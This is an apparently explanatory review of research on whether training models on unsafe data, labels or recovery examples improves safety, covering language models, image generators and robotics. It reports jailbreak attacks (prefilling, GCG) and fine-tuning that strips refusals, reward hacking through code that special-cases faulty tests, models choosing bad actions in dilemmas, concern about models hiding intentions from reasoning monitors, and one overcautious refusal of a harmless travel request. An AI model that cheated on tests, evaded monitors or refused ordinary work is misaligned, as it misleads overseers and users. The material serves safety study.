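These results seem to conflict with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels should be used from the start. But before the labels were introduced, Korbak and colleagues' models trained on unfiltered text, including abuse, while Sam and colleagues' models trained on safe text and so had fewer bad habits to unlearn. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning the basics of language first. They haven't tested this explanation, and the models that started on the safety material later also saw less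 of it in total.

Including safety material from the start of training did not visibly harm general ability. The model trained this way averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 36.1% for the filtered model. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 12.7% and the filtered model scored 6.0%. Sam and colleagues attribute these results to the quality of the rewritten text.

The study is fairly good evidence that teaching a model about harm works better than deleting all mention of it. It is weaker evidence for keeping raw unsafe text, because the filtered model was trained without the rewritten documents and refusals as well as the harmful originals. A developer could write explanations and refusals without training on the originals.

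### Safety verdicts inside the text

SafeLM's random tags often come before the harmful passage they are supposed to mark, so the model doesn't get much practice at judging what it has just read. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, (a different group from the one behind the 4chan experiment) put the label after the text instead. They call their method Safety Reflection Pretraining. It prepares each training document as follows:

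1. A program splits the document into segments of up to 100 words, keeping sentences whole where it can.
2. A small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, judges each segment.
3. The program inserts the verdict after the segment. This is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence.
4. After each "Unsafe" verdict, the program adds the marker that normally ends a document, so the model learns to stop there.

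The model then trains on the document as usual, predicting the verdicts along with the rest of the text. The sample answers used in post-training also contain verdicts, one on the user's request at the start and another after every segment. The finished model therefore writes a verdict on its own answer after each segment, and ends the answer if the verdict is "Unsafe".

Li and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with safety verdicts included in pretraining. They compared it with a model trained on verdicts only in post-training, and tested how well each judged answers to harmful and harmless requests. Recall, the share of unsafe answers recognized, was 91.22% for the model with verdicts in pretraining and 80.35% for the other. Precision, the share of "Unsafe" verdicts that were correct, was lower, at 94.89% compared with 97.75%.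 For every 1,000 unsafe answers, the model with verdicts in pretraining missed about 88 instead of 197, but raised about 49 false alarms instead of 18.

Since both models had learned to give verdicts, the gain comes from practicing on the much more varied text of pretraining. The gain may shrink in larger models. Li and colleagues trained versions with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and the model with verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size, though it never caught up with the one that had them in pretraining. They suggest that adding verdicts to only the later part of pretraining might give most of the benefit at a lower cost.

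They also attacked models of the main size. In one attack, called prefilling, the attacker wrote the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and the model continued it. The other attacks used GCG on two collections of harmful requests. The table shows how often the model complied, as judged by another language model.

| Stage with verdicts | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
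| None | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from post-training. Verdicts in pretraining more than halved the remaining successes of two of the three attacks, but they didn't help on their own, because ordinary post-training taught the model to answer without them. The same could happen to Korbak and colleagues' tags. They tested their models straight after pretraining, but a chatbot goes through much more training before anyone uses it.

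More frequent verdicts also made the prefilling attack less successful. In smaller models with 360 million parameters, the attack succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words, 27% with one every 200 and 39% with one every 300. A model that checks itself less often can write more of a harmful answer before it stops.

The verdicts did little harm to the main model's usefulness. It scored 46.8% on six tests of general knowledge and common sense, compared with 47.6% for the model without verdicts, and it was slightly better at following instructions. SafeLM was worse at following instructions when Li and colleagues tested it, because it refused so many harmless requests. For example, it declined to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare because it considered this culturally inappropriate.

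Safety Reflection Pretraining is better evidence for adding labels than for keeping unsafe data. The educational web pages had already been filtered for quality, so most of the segments were probably safe. In a separate experiment with an invented medical world, Li and colleagues removed the harmful statements from the data and added verdicts to what remained. They didn't train a model on web text with verdicts on the safe segments alone, so they couldn't measure how much the unsafe segments contributed.

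### When outsiders control the model

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model would keep giving verdicts after someone fine-tuned it on other data. They first assumed that the model stays on the developer's servers and customers fine-tune it through a paid service. As precautions, the developer can then mix a few of its own examples, such as 30, into the customer's data and start every answer with the marker that introduces a verdict.

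With both precautions, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on math problems, and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, the figures were 20.75% and 79.5%. The method gives open-weight models little protection against a determined attacker, who can download the model and skip both precautions. Li and colleagues tried adding to each verdict a short explanation of how neighboring segments are linked, but this didn't solve the problem.

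Filtering has the advantage here, because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing facts. A model trained on labeled unsafe text already has those facts, so the attacker only has to change how it behaves.

### Instructions that account for bad examples

Inoculation prompting, which two groups described in October 2025, applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. Developers often have training examples that teach a useful skill along with a bad habit. A set of programming answers might contain mostly good code but also some answers that cheat by working only on the provided test cases. The developer keeps the cheating answers but adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for cheating, such as a request for code that passes the given tests and fails on other inputs. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

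This method reverses conditional training, in which the developer asks for good behavior when the model is used. Here the developer asks for bad behavior during training and stops asking afterward. If the training prompts didn't ask for cheating, the model could only fit the cheating answers by becoming more inclined to cheat in general. When the prompts do ask for it, the model can fit those answers by following instructions, so training is less likely to change how it behaves the rest of the time.

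In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an added instruction that it always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model still used capitals but answered in English. It had mostly learned only the habit that the instruction didn't describe. The same method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

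Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings, including the cheating code. It reduced the bad habits with little loss of the skills the developers wanted. Instructions worked better if they strongly drew out the bad behavior before fine-tuning. This fits the explanation above, because the examples then contain less that is new to the model.

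The method works only on faults the developer knows about and can describe. It is also less suited to a web corpus than to fine-tuning data, where each example has a prompt that the developer can edit.

### Objections to labeling

Labels come from the same kind of classifier that filters use, so they contain the same mistakes. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard on answers to harmful and harmless requests. It caught 91.3% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the safe ones. At those rates, if one segment in 100 of the training data were unsafe, about four fifths of the "Unsafe" verdicts would be wrong. The model that Qwen3Guard helped to train has almost the same recall, which suggests that it learned to copy the classifier's judgment, including the unsafe text it misses.

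Wrongly labeling harmless text as unsafe does less damage than deleting it because the model still learns from the text, but the label also teaches the model to avoid writing anything similar. If a classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse, filtering leaves the model less familiar with that dialect, while labeling may leave the model able to read it but unlikely to use it. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to label the training data and to grade the results, so their toxicity scores can't reveal such mistakes.

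Someone could also use the tag to request bad text. Korbak and colleagues confirm that their models tended to produce toxic text when given the "bad" tag, though not every time, because the tag also covered many harmless sentences. A commenter on their post proposed deleting the tag from the model before release. Korbak and colleagues agreed and suggested also blocking the corresponding direction in the model's activations. These changes would stop casual misuse, but someone with the model's parameters could probably still get toxic text by fine-tuning it on a small set of toxic posts. Inoculation prompting carries a similar risk, since it trains the model to obey requests for bad behavior.

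Labels are least useful for hazardous knowledge, because the model still learns whatever the labeled text contains. This matters less for toxic text, because most people who want to write an insult can already do so without a model. SafeLM's rewriting might remove the most dangerous steps from a virology paper, but it is meant to preserve information, so the rewritten paper could easily remain useful to an attacker. Sam and colleagues measured how often their models complied with harmful requests, as did Li and colleagues, but neither group measured how much dangerous biology or chemistry the models knew.

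## Whether a model trained on filtered data can be made to behave safely

Labeling text leaves dangerous facts in the model, so a developer who worries about pathogens will probably still want to delete some text. But deleting it doesn't determine how the model answers questions about the missing subject. When Rathi and Radford asked one of their filtered models how adults get botulism, it listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. That answer wouldn't help a poisoner, but it could harm someone who is ill. The model should decline such questions, which requires it to recognize them.

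Critics of filtering doubt that a model can learn to refuse questions about something it has never read about. They also doubt that safe training data leads to safe behavior. Researchers have tested both doubts, and their results support the second more than the first.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested refusal on their largest models, again with medicine as the forbidden subject. They first trained the models to chat, then fine-tuned them to give one-sentence refusals to questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of medical questions that people often type into search engines. The same fine-tuning taught the models to respond normally to everyday non-medical requests from a second collection, Alpaca. They then counted refusals on new questions from both sets, repeating the refusal training three times.

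The model trained with token removal did best. It refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model can't have refused much more than half of the medical questions, which is a low baseline for a model that had just been trained to refuse them. Commercial chatbots go through far more refusal training, and an unfiltered one could probably learn to decline medical questions without much trouble. The experiment is good evidence that removing a subject needn't make refusal harder to teach, but weaker evidence that removal would help a developer with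 the resources for thorough post-training.

The poor result for document filtering also depends on the form of the refusal. Rathi and Radford repeated the experiment with a single special token in place of the refusal sentence. Token removal again did much better than no filtering, but the document-filtered model now refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical questions. Most developers who filter delete whole documents, so this result is more encouraging for them.

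### Unfamiliar words and familiar words

These results seem to contradict two toxicity studies, one by Longpre and colleagues and one that added 4chan posts to the training data, in which models trained on less abuse were worse at detecting it. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a token-filtered model can refuse when it meets unfamiliar words, but abuse often uses familiar ones.

Training data with abusive posts filtered out still contains the word "vermin" in advice on pest control. To recognize abuse, a model has to distinguish that use from a writer calling the neighbors vermin, which is harder to learn without examples.

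Rathi and Radford tested this explanation with probes, which they first used to classify words as medical or non-medical from each model's activations. The filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. The researchers then used probes to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Both subjects were equally unfamiliar to the token-filtered models, so unfamiliarity could not help tell them apart. These models did much worse than the unfiltered and document-filtered ones, as the explanation predicts.

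Token filtering made refusal easiest to teach, but it also left models least able to tell one medical subject from another. The second test used only models with 61 million parameters, the smallest in the main experiments, and larger models might do better at it, as they did at the first. If they don't, a developer could train a token-filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble training it to discuss strokes and refuse questions about anthrax. That may be acceptable for a subject the developer wants to block entirely, but it would be a problem if a nurse asking about flu vaccines got the same refusal as someone hoping to spread the flu.

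Document filtering may have caused trouble because it removes the subject only partly, though Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation. About three quarters of the documents in their corpus contained at least one medical token, but their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents. The model was therefore trained on many passing mentions of medical words but little text that explained them. Those words would be too familiar to stand out, yet the model would not have seen enough to learn what they meant.

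A model that can recognize a harmful request may not refuse it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li et al., 2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful answers complied with most harmful requests, even though probes could still easily identify those requests from the models' activations.

Rathi and Radford's encouraging result therefore applies mainly to hazardous knowledge with its own technical vocabulary. It probably doesn't extend to software agents, since the command that clears a temporary folder can also delete a customer's records. Even for hazardous knowledge, an attacker could describe a dangerous experiment in everyday cooking terms, and the model would have no unfamiliar words to react to. The questions in HealthSearchQA don't test for this, because they came from people who had no reason to disguise what they were asking.

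### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Li and colleagues, who developed Safety Reflection Pretraining, argue that even a perfect filter wouldn't be enough to make a model safe, because the model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. This is hard to test on web pages because nobody can agree on exactly what is harmful or check everything the model has read. They therefore invented a small medical world, MedSafetyWorld, and wrote all the training text using templates.

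In this world, drugs have fixed effects. Some are good, such as lower blood pressure, and others are harmful, such as heart failure. Some effects occur only when a patient takes two drugs together. The training text states these facts in two directions, from a drug to its effect and from an effect to a drug that causes it. This gives four kinds of statement:

| Kind of statement | Example | Ordinary filter | Stricter filter |
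|---|---|---|---|
| Drug to good effect | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Kept | Kept |
| Good effect to drug | To lower blood pressure, take drug A | Kept | Kept |
| Drug to harmful effect | Drug B causes heart failure | Kept | Deleted |
| Harmful effect to drug | To cause heart failure, give drug B | Deleted | Deleted |

Li and colleagues count only the last kind of question as harmful. A patient may have a good reason to ask whether a drug damages the heart, but in the experiment's world, anyone who asks for a drug that causes heart failure wants to hurt somebody. A real pharmacist might ask for the same information without meaning harm, but the experiment needed a clear rule.

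The researchers trained five models from scratch, each with 135 million parameters and on about 2.5 billion tokens. One model got all four kinds of statement, and two got the filtered versions in the table. For the fourth, the researchers rewrote the harmful statements to describe the outcome as dangerous. The fifth got the data from the ordinary filter with safety reflections (regular verdicts on the preceding text) added.

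After post-training, all five models refused direct requests for harmful answers. Li and colleagues then tried two attacks. In one, they wrote the first word or marker of the answer and let the model continue. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on a harmless task, which often weakens refusals.

The model trained with the ordinary filter gave harmful answers in 30.6% of cases under the first attack and 43.2% under the second, although its pretraining data contained no statements of the harmful kind. The data still included the statement that drug B causes heart failure. It also included many good effects stated in both directions, from which the model could learn to reverse a fact. By reversing the statement about drug B, the model could infer what the filter had deleted.

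Rewriting did even worse than the ordinary filter, at 43.0% and 62.0%. A warning against using drug B to cause heart failure presumably still teaches the model that drug B causes heart failure.

The stricter filter brought both figures close to zero, because it left no harmful effects in the training data for the model to reason about. But it also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of this loss may have been inevitable, because Li and colleagues treat questions about side effects as safe. If their test included such questions, this model could not have learned the answers.

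With safety reflections, harmful answers fell to 7.6% under the first attack and 2.2% under the second, while accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%. A developer can therefore combine filtering with teaching a model to judge what it writes. In this case, the combination worked much better than the ordinary filter alone, and was slightly less safe than the stricter filter but far more useful.

However, the reflections leave the underlying facts in the model. The model can probably still work out which drug causes heart failure, and has only learned to stop before giving the answer. That is a serious weakness if outsiders can download the model and train away the habit of checking, as Li and colleagues found with their larger models. The stricter filter should protect better against this, since an attacker would have to supply the missing facts.

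Harmful answers are unusually easy to work out in the invented world of MedSafetyWorld. The model can infer each one in a single step from a sentence in its training data, and it practices that same step on safe examples. Growing a dangerous virus takes many steps, and harmless text may leave out the most important details, which would explain why filtering worked better in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. Poisoning someone with ordinary medicine is much closer to the MedSafetyWorld case, because the leaflet in the box lists the side effects.

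Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models trained on real text. SafeLM, which was pretrained on filtered and rewritten data, refused almost all direct requests. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% even with SafeBeam. The model with safety reflections complied with 7%. But this comparison is less controlled than the one in MedSafetyWorld. The two models differed in training data and post-training, and only the one with safety reflections had the extra marker that prompts it to begin each answer with a verdict.

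### Image models trained without unsafe images

Image generators can also produce harmful material that was missing from their training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator, whose main network has 1.2 billion parameters, on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million AI-generated images, of which a safety classifier flagged 96,000 (1.2%) for content such as violence, nudity, hate or self-harm.

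One model was trained on the collection without the flagged pictures, and another on the collection with them. Two more were trained with extra copies of the unsafe pictures, which raised their share of the collection to 5% or 9.6%. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts intended to draw out unsafe content.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
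|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced unsafe images without measurably reducing image quality, but about one in six images from the model trained without flagged pictures was still unsafe. With the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, so the training data made a difference only with prompts meant to elicit something harmful.

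The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in the full collection and 26.2% in a collection of one million. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so training on the smaller collection repeated each unsafe picture more often. To separate the effect of repetition from that of share, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on a collection with 0.6% unsafe pictures. Its rate of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 18.4% halfway through to 18.8% at the end.

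The classifier might have missed some unsafe pictures. To check, Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers and deleted every picture that any of them flagged, which removed 14.7% of the collection. The share of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. The share rose to 23.1% when they trained a model on 1.5 million real images from the web, none of which had been flagged as unsafe.

Another possible source was the text encoder, the part of the system that turns a prompt into numbers the image generator can use. Friedrich and colleagues had taken theirs from an existing language model, so filtering the pictures did not change it. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder altered to handle unsafe content more safely, reduced unsafe outputs to 9.6%. But removing the direction that represented unsafe content from the original encoder did not lower the rate. The encoder seems to account for part of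 the problem, though not through a single direction that a developer could delete.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude, mostly by ruling out other explanations, that the rest comes from the image generator's ability to combine what it has learned. A model that can draw people, kitchen knives and red paint can probably draw a stabbing. The researchers did not test whether removing pictures of knives, for example, would prevent pictures of stabbings. Such a filter would also remove many cooking pictures, much as the stricter filter in MedSafetyWorld removed facts about side effects.

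Fine-tuning on a small set of entirely safe real images then increased unsafe outputs. In the model trained on no flagged images, their share rose by 8.7 percentage points. Training on real images from the start had also led to more unsafe outputs in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, so the switch from artificial to real images may explain part of the increase.

### Removing or outweighing stories about bad AI

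The experiments on drug facts and images tested what a model can produce when someone pushes it, while Tice and colleagues tested what a model does when nobody is asking for harm. They varied the text about AI in the training data, then gave the models dilemmas with one good and one bad action. Their filter deleted documents about AI, along with unflattering ones about other intelligent non-humans, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining ones.

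The table shows how much of the filtered model's early advantage remained after post-training. It also includes models trained on artificial documents in which an AI faces similar dilemmas and chooses either badly or well. Most had these documents in their data throughout pretraining, but one had them only in an extra stage at the end. The last column shows results when the model was told to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

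| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Ordinary, bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Ordinary, bad examples at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary, good examples throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3% |

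Post-training barely changed the filtered model's rate of bad choices but roughly halved that of the unfiltered model, which had seen bad examples throughout. The filtered model's advantage therefore shrank from about 14 percentage points to 4. With other instructions, the remaining advantage was larger, up to about 10 points. The filtered model may have known too little about the bad behavior for post-training to discourage it.

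But Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. In the model trained with bad examples throughout, the rate of bad choices also dropped sharply at the start of the last stage of pretraining, even though the share of bad examples stayed the same. The researchers couldn't explain the drop.

In the study by Tice and colleagues, the model that saw bad examples at the end of pretraining turned out worse than any other, even after post-training. In the study by Lu and colleagues, by contrast, harmful material added late made refusals last longer. That material included critiques of the unsafe answers and better versions of them, while the documents from Tice and colleagues showed an AI doing the wrong thing and gave its reasons for rejecting the alternative. A model is likely to learn different things from these two kinds of text, especially if that text comes last in training.

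When the training data included good examples, filtering made no consistent difference after post-training, so a developer could probably leave the other text about AI unfiltered. Many of the good examples contained harmful ideas themselves, since they showed an AI considering a bad action before deciding against it. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had seen almost no such dilemmas. On a separate personality test before post-training, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, which they attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

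The researchers wrote the good examples to match many of the test questions, so the models may partly have learned the right answers to those questions. A second set of 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. On this second set, the model with good examples made bad choices 6% of the time before post-training, compared with 22% for the filtered model and 40% for the unfiltered one. The benefit of the good examples therefore extended to new questions, at least when they resembled the old ones.

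Tice and colleagues also tried classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The novels helped much less than the documents about specific dilemmas. All the tests were multiple-choice, and a model that picks the right answer may still behave badly when it has real tools and a long task.

Tice and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, still think it can be useful to filter out details of how developers monitor a model. A developer could filter out those details and also add good examples.

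### Honest answers and dishonest reasoning

In fine-tuning, where datasets are often small, a developer can check every example by hand. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* and still ended up with a model that did more reward hacking, which means exploiting the way its work is graded instead of doing the task properly.

They gave programming problems to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. For a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, for example, a test might expect 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass every test was to write code that made an exception for the faulty one. The experiment then went as follows:

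1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They generated ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. An automated judge did most of the checking, and the researchers removed two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers.

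Afterward, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the instruction stayed in the prompts during training, the model cheated less often than before.

The likely cause is the model's reasoning before each answer. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest examples and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In one example, the model considered adding a workaround for the incorrect results, then decided to write correct code first. The instruction in the prompt explained why the reasoning mentioned the tests. With the instruction removed, the model learned to reason about passing tests without being asked, which sometimes led it to cheat on new problems.

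Inoculation prompting adds a request for bad behavior to the training prompts. Azarbal and colleagues instead removed such a request, and the model's usual behavior got worse even though every final answer in the training data was honest.

The effect also depended on how much a model cheated to begin with. The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. But every model cheated more than it did when trained with the instruction left in. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, and they affected other models too, so the cause can't just be a hidden quirk that GPT-4o-mini passes on to itself.

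Azarbal and colleagues think this is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, because developers don't normally ask for cheating and then delete the request. They tested only one kind of programming task. They also did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning caused the cheating.

Still, the experiment shows another weakness in filtering a coding agent's attempts by their results. A filter that checks only the finished code would keep all 146 answers. Checking the whole text may not be enough either, because Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

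A developer could also discard answers with suspicious reasoning, and readers of the post suggested testing this. Azarbal was wary of a related idea, rewarding a model based on what a monitor finds in its reasoning. Many safety researchers avoid that kind of training because the model may learn to hide its intentions while still acting on them.

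## Recovering from mistakes in driving, robotics and software agents

A model trained only on good behavior will still make mistakes, and it then has to continue from where they leave it. A driving policy trained only on flawless drives has no examples of steering back from the verge, so it may steer wrongly and end up even further from the situations in its training data. Researchers call this difference between the situations in training and those in use covariate shift.

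### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a policy copies an expert on a task with T steps. In the situations the expert gets into, it picks the wrong action with probability ε. Each step costs between 0 and 1 point, with higher costs for worse outcomes. The policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

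T² × ε

The square appears because an error can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil every later step. For some tasks, the extra loss does grow this fast.

Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erring at each step (ε = 0.001) as long as it stays where the expert would be, and its task takes 100 steps (T = 100). In the worst case, it never recovers from its first error, so every later step is also a mistake. The chance that it has erred by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and summing this over all T steps gives the expected number of mistakes, about 4.9. A policy that recovers immediately makes T × ε mistakes on average, or 0.1.

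| Error rate per step | Steps | Mistakes if it never recovers | Mistakes if it recovers at once | Bound, T² × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 37.2 | 1 | 100 |

When a task doubles in length, a policy that can't recover makes nearly four times as many mistakes, while one that can recover makes twice as many.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It gets the missing examples by letting the policy go wrong:

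1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

DAgger keeps the bad situations but not the bad actions. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most

u × T × ε

plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the trained policies themselves get into, which may be higher than before because those situations are more varied. The other factor, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 5 points, a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.1% has a bound of 0.5 points, plus the constant. If the mistake is beyond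 repair, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is back up to 10. Corrections only help with mistakes that somebody can correct.

DAgger is also awkward to use on a real car, because a half-trained policy has to drive into dangerous situations while an expert works out what it should have done.

### Artificial mistakes in driving data

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) avoided this problem by training on synthetic mistakes. The researchers, at Google's self-driving sister company Waymo, had about 60 days of recorded expert driving that contained no collisions. A policy that only imitated this driving could follow a lane and stop at red lights, but it sometimes got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

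To create mistakes, the team took a recorded stretch of driving, moved the car at its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction, and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new position and back to the original route. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road, and the team kept them. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

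They also penalized predicted paths that overlapped other vehicles or left the road. In the final version, they switched off imitation for a random half of the examples, so the model learned from those using only the penalties and a few related objectives.

In one test, the simulated car approached a curve from 20 different starting points, off-center and at the wrong angle. The plain cloning policy never recovered. All the policies trained with the altered examples recovered from the slower half of the approaches. The two that recovered in all 20 were also trained with the penalties and with less weight on imitation. In another 20 scenarios with a parked car, the final version had a collision rate of 10%, while every other version hit the car about half the time.

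The altered examples showed the policy how to return to the lane, but they weren't enough at higher speeds. The policy also had to learn that some paths in its training data were bad. This agrees with the mathematics of reweighting, in which any example with a positive weight trains the policy to imitate it to some degree.

Bansal and colleagues also compared the policies' predictions with what human drivers did in ordinary recorded driving. The plain cloning policy matched the humans more closely than the final version did, though it drove much worse. A developer who tests models only on good trajectories may therefore pick the one that can't recover.

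### Policies that have never seen the danger

Steering back to safety also requires recognizing what is unsafe. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives a small example in which good demonstrations don't show what is unsafe. A simulated traveler crosses a grid of 64 squares to reach a goal, with a 20% chance of going in a random direction on each move. Even an expert who knows which squares are unsafe has a 24.6% chance of entering one.

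Zhou and Li collected 10,000 of the expert's trips, none of which touched an unsafe square. This amounts to filtering by outcome. An algorithm then inferred from the trips what the expert was trying to achieve and computed a policy to achieve it. The algorithm inferred that the goal was valuable but not that any squares were dangerous. The resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe square, more than three times the expert's.

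Zhou and Li addressed this by using a program to find how each candidate policy could reach an unsafe square. The learner then looked for a policy that resembled the expert's trips and differed from the dangerous trips the program had found. This lowered the risk to 19.0% or, with a stricter limit, to 4.2%. But the program needed a complete map of the unsafe squares, which nobody has for city traffic.

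Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead used human feedback to teach a learner about danger. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the world responds to actions. It then uses this model to generate trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The method concentrates on trajectories whose labels are uncertain, those predicted to be very good or very bad, and those unlike any labeled before.

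One test of ReQueST used a simple navigation task with a trap in one corner. The agent started in the opposite corner during training and near the trap in the final test. Two comparison methods asked for labels only on places the agent visited during training, and they didn't learn to recognize any of the unsafe positions. Their agents fell into the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST recognized all the unsafe positions, and its agent never fell in.

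The experiment shows that a learner can't be expected to avoid a hazard missing from its data, but the setup made this result almost certain. Reddy and colleagues placed the trap where the comparison methods would rarely find it, and the "person" was a program that always gave the right label. ReQueST also needs data to build its model of the world. In these experiments that data came from random exploration, which may take the robot into unsafe places. But a developer can reuse the model for many later tasks, so the robot doesn't have to visit those places again for each one.

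### Learning from recorded accidents

ReQueST uses unsafe examples to train a model that scores situations, and the policy never imitates those examples. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) does the same with recordings of robots breaking safety rules, for example by hitting a wall or toppling a block.

They used the recordings to train a risk estimator, which predicts how likely an action is to lead to a violation later. On the hill road described earlier, such an estimator could learn the risk of driving fast only from data that included the crashes.

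The same recordings also train a recovery policy solely to reduce the estimated risk. A separate task policy learns to do the job. When it proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a set limit, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy is trained on what happens after each proposal, so it gradually learns which proposals get the job done.

To collect violations, the researchers steered a simulated robot toward the nearest obstacle, or added random movements to its arm when it was close enough to knock something over. They compared Recovery RL with five earlier safety methods on six simulated tasks, using the ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was about three times as high, though the team ran each method only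 three times.

Most of the competing methods had a risk estimator trained on the same violations, but used it to adjust a single policy that also had to do the task. The comparison therefore shows that how a developer uses unsafe data matters. A version of Recovery RL that skipped the training on recorded violations did much worse at extracting a block without toppling others, which is better evidence that the data itself helps. The full method still worked well on this task with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000.

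In most tasks, the recovery policy had already taken over when a violation happened, so the system had detected the danger but couldn't get out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the risk estimator could call for a human instead in such cases.

### Imitating only the recoveries that worked

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots alongside a ready-made recovery controller that takes over when the robot leans or sinks too far from its normal posture. They tried to make the task policy less dependent on this controller. The recordings contain both controllers' actions, but standard training treats them all as the task policy's choices, which distorts what the policy learns.

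SafeExplorer applies the usual training only to steps the main policy chose itself. It also trains the main policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only on recoveries that returned the robot to the safe range. The table compares how often the robot fell during training with SafeExplorer and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which was run without a recovery controller. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

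| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction after counting the recovery controller's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (runs in a flat plane) | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2-fold |
| Unitree Go1 (robot dog) | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

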